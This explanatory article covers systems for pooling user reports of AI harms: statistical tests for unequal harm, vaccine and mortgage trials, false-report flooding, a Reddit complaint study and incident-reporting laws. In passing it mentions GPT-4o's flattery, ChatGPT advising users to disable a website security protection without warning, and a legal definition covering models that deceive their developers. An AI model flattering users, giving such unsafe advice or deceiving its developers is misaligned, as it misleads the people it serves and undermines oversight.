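- People affected by one particular AI system report their own experiences with it.
- Someone combines the reports continuously to describe how the system behaves.
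- Certain results lead the organization running the scheme to act.

AI incident databases do not meet this definition because they mostly collect news stories about any AI system. One entry, for example, describes New Orleans police using facial recognition software that the city had banned. Because such entries describe misuse of the software, even a large number of them would not show how often it misidentifies people. Bug bounties collect reports about a particular system, but the company usually fixes and pays for each bug separately. Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets all three conditions.

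The complaint system of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how a channel outside AI can handle individual reports without looking for patterns among them. The bureau passes each complaint about a bank or lender to the company, which has to respond. This can help the person who complained, but a company could settle a thousand similar complaints without anyone asking why there were so many. Dai and colleagues are not aware of any enforcement or legislation that resulted from the complaint database. There may still have been some, and the bureau has said that complaints inform its supervision of companies. Academic researchers have found troubling patterns in the same complaints, so the data are good enough to reveal them.

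The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of health problems after vaccination. Reporting is voluntary for patients, but manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events. Officials check whether a particular problem follows a particular vaccine unusually often, and investigate if it does. They do not try to determine whether the vaccine caused each reported problem.

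Such systems work even though most side effects are never reported to them. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated what share of drug side effects went unreported. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. The true number of cases is therefore about 17 times the number reported at the median, and between 6 and 50 times across the middle half. This makes the total number of reports a poor guide to how common a side effect is. But if under-reporting is similar among young and old people, the reports can still show that a side effect is more common in one age group.

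Two projects have applied the same idea to algorithms. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser add-on to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of these videos, and people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything as a result. FairFare, which pools data on rideshare drivers' pay, contributed to legislation. But projects run by outsiders often depend on grants, and some have closed.

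### A test for unequal harm

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how to tell from reports alone that a system harms one group more than others. Their method compares the group's share of reports with its share of users. Let *u* be the share of users who belong to the group and *s* its share of reports. The test raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that

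*s* > *β* · *u*

where *β* allows for the possibility that some groups simply report more. If the group files at most *b* times as many reports per harmful experience as the average, then an alarm means that it suffers harm at a rate of at least *β*/*b* times the average. With *β* = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, for instance, the group's rate of harm is at least 1.4 times the average.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of a chatbot's users and may report up to 1.5 times as often as average for the same amount of harm. Up to 15% of reports is then unremarkable. If 44 of the first 200 reports (22%) come from the group, a simple one-time test gives

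z = (0.22 − 0.15) / √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200) ≈ 2.8

which means that the excess is 2.8 times the typical random variation. If the group's true share were 15%, a result this extreme would occur less than 1% of the time.

No one filing a report needs to know that the system is unfair, so the test suits cases such as loan refusals by a biased algorithm.

### Why repeated checks need a higher threshold

The one-time test is valid only if the person running it decides in advance to look once, after 200 reports. But a reporting system runs for years, and its operators will keep looking because they want to find problems quickly. Each look adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 5% risk per look and fresh reports each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 looks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The risk grows more slowly if operators recheck all the reports as they accumulate, because each look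 reuses most of the earlier data. But if the group's true share is exactly 15%, someone who never stops checking will eventually get a false alarm.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. In one version, the number of reports needed from the group is

*t* · *βu* + *C* · √(2.07 · *t* · ln(*G* · (2 + log₂ *t*)² / *α*))

Here *t* is the number of reports so far, *G* is the number of groups tested and *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. The first term is the number of reports that would be unremarkable, and the second is a safety margin. *C* reflects random variation. Setting *C* to ½ makes the guarantee hold for any number of reports. The smaller value √(*βu*(1 − *βu*)) makes the test faster but only approximately valid.

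Their other version works like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets before every report that it will come from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share were 15%. With a moderate stake, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.425, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.925. If the group's true share is 15% or less, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the share is higher than 15%.

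For the invented group, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the thresholds after 200 reports are:

| When the operator checks | Test | Reports needed from the group |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Simple test | 39 |
| After every report | Bet with the stake above | 44 |
| After every report | Formula, approximate | 50 |
| After every report | Formula, fully guaranteed | 58 |

The 44 reports would be just enough for the gambler, who would have about $31, but too few for either version of the formula. If the group's share stayed at 22%, the approximate version would raise an alarm after about 420 reports. Testing many groups at once raises the threshold surprisingly little. With 29 groups, the approximate threshold after 200 reports rises from 50 to 54.

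### Trials on vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran their tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. Doctors first described scattered cases, and later studies established that the risk was highest among young men. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and ignored any group overrepresented by less than a factor of two. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, the last dated 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May.

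That is impressively few, but the researchers already knew to select reports that mentioned myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would first have had to suspect it. The researchers suggest that the doctors' case studies could have raised that suspicion. The test would then have shown who was most at risk.

Harm was harder to detect in mortgage lending. The researchers took about 183,000 loan applications that three large American lenders had refused in 2019 and simulated which applicants would complain. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to flag a group at *β* = 1.2, and that group's true rate of unfair refusals averaged 1.7 times the overall rate. At *β* = 1.8, the test needed about 16,400 reports.

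The approximate test was faster but sometimes misleading. In one simulation, the applicants with the worst finances complained most, although lenders had better reasons to refuse them. At *β* = 1.6, the test raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged first had a rate of unfair refusals only 5% above average. The test had correctly found that these groups sent too many reports, but the extra reports didn't reflect much extra harm.

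Using the test on a chatbot would also require knowing each group's share of users, which outsiders rarely know. A developer could more easily group reports by model version or server, much as the researchers suggest grouping vaccine reports by batch. Without such a grouping, the test cannot find a fault that affects everyone equally, such as GPT-4o's flattery, because each group's share of reports stays the same.

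### Organized false reports

A sequential test protects against errors due to chance but not against deliberately false reports. Suppose the invented group is treated fairly and sends 20 of 200 reports. If someone adds 38 false reports in the group's name, the approximate test will raise an alarm. False reports can also hide a real problem. If the group sends 220 of 1,000 reports, adding 467 false reports from outside the group will reduce its share from 22% to 15%. Dai and colleagues compare this to review bombing, in which crowds flood a website with ratings to raise or lower a product's score.

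Software companies have already found that AI makes false and worthless reports much easier to write. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-generated reports overloading security teams and burying a serious flaw. GitHub now has separate public and private bug bounty schemes after a similar surge of reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

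A developer can verify that a reported exchange at least took place by accepting only reports linked to a conversation in its own records. But this makes it harder for users to report anonymously, and only the developer can do it. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reporters state how often the bad output appears when they try relevant prompts. Anyone with access to the model can then repeat the test. Repeating the test works well for a dangerous answer to a single question, but poorly for a user's delusion that developed over three weeks.

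### What users reported on Reddit

Researchers can also combine complaints that people never submitted to any reporting system. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. They had an AI model pick out the risks that people described and sort them into the seven categories of a US government framework. It found 32,302 mentions:

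| Category | Typical complaint | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | False or inconsistent answers | 58% |
| Accountable and transparent | Unclear what the company or model is doing | 16% |
| Secure and resilient | Outages, ways around safeguards | 9% |
| Safe | Emotional dependence, dangerous advice | 6% |
| Fair | Stereotypes | 5% |
| Privacy | Loss of control over personal data | 4% |
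| Explainable | No reason given for an answer | 1% |

The order probably depends as much on what people can notice as on what goes wrong. A false answer or an outage is often obvious, while Li and colleagues suggest that problems of fairness and transparency may be harder to see. Some of the more serious complaints came from people with specialist knowledge. One user recognized that ChatGPT had recommended turning off a security protection across a whole website without mentioning the danger, advice that a beginner might have followed.

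Complaints about safety and fairness were more common than expected for ChatGPT, as were complaints about privacy for Gemini and about security and resilience, particularly service interruptions, for Claude. This does not show which chatbot is most dangerous, since the researchers did not know how many people used each one or for what. The sample also favors complaints that other readers enjoyed or recognized, because the researchers collected top-ranking posts.

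The smallest categories are the least certain. On a sample of 200 entries, the AI model agreed with the researchers' classification 87% of the time. If it did equally well on the rest, it put about 4,200 mentions in the wrong category, while the "explainable" category contains only about 400. No one checked whether the complaints were true. Developers could use the study to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate how often any of these problems occurs.

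### Who may report, and who must

New laws mostly require AI companies to report on themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office must also provide a channel for any member of the public to report such incidents. Starting in 2027, it must produce an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed.

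Few of the harms users notice would qualify. The law's definition covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. A person whose chatbot recommended the wrong dose of medicine would usually have to report it elsewhere.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large developers, takes effect at the same time and also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company has been ignoring its users' reports, which users can't check themselves.

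The European Union's AI Act gives individuals a broader right to complain. Under Article 85, anyone with reason to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations. The authorities must take complaints into account, but the Act does not require them to combine complaints statistically. Someone harmed by behavior that the Act permits has no grounds for such a complaint.

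The EU's AI Act separately requires companies to report serious incidents. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report them to the EU's AI Office since August 2025. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report them to national authorities. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 73 will probably produce few reports before then.
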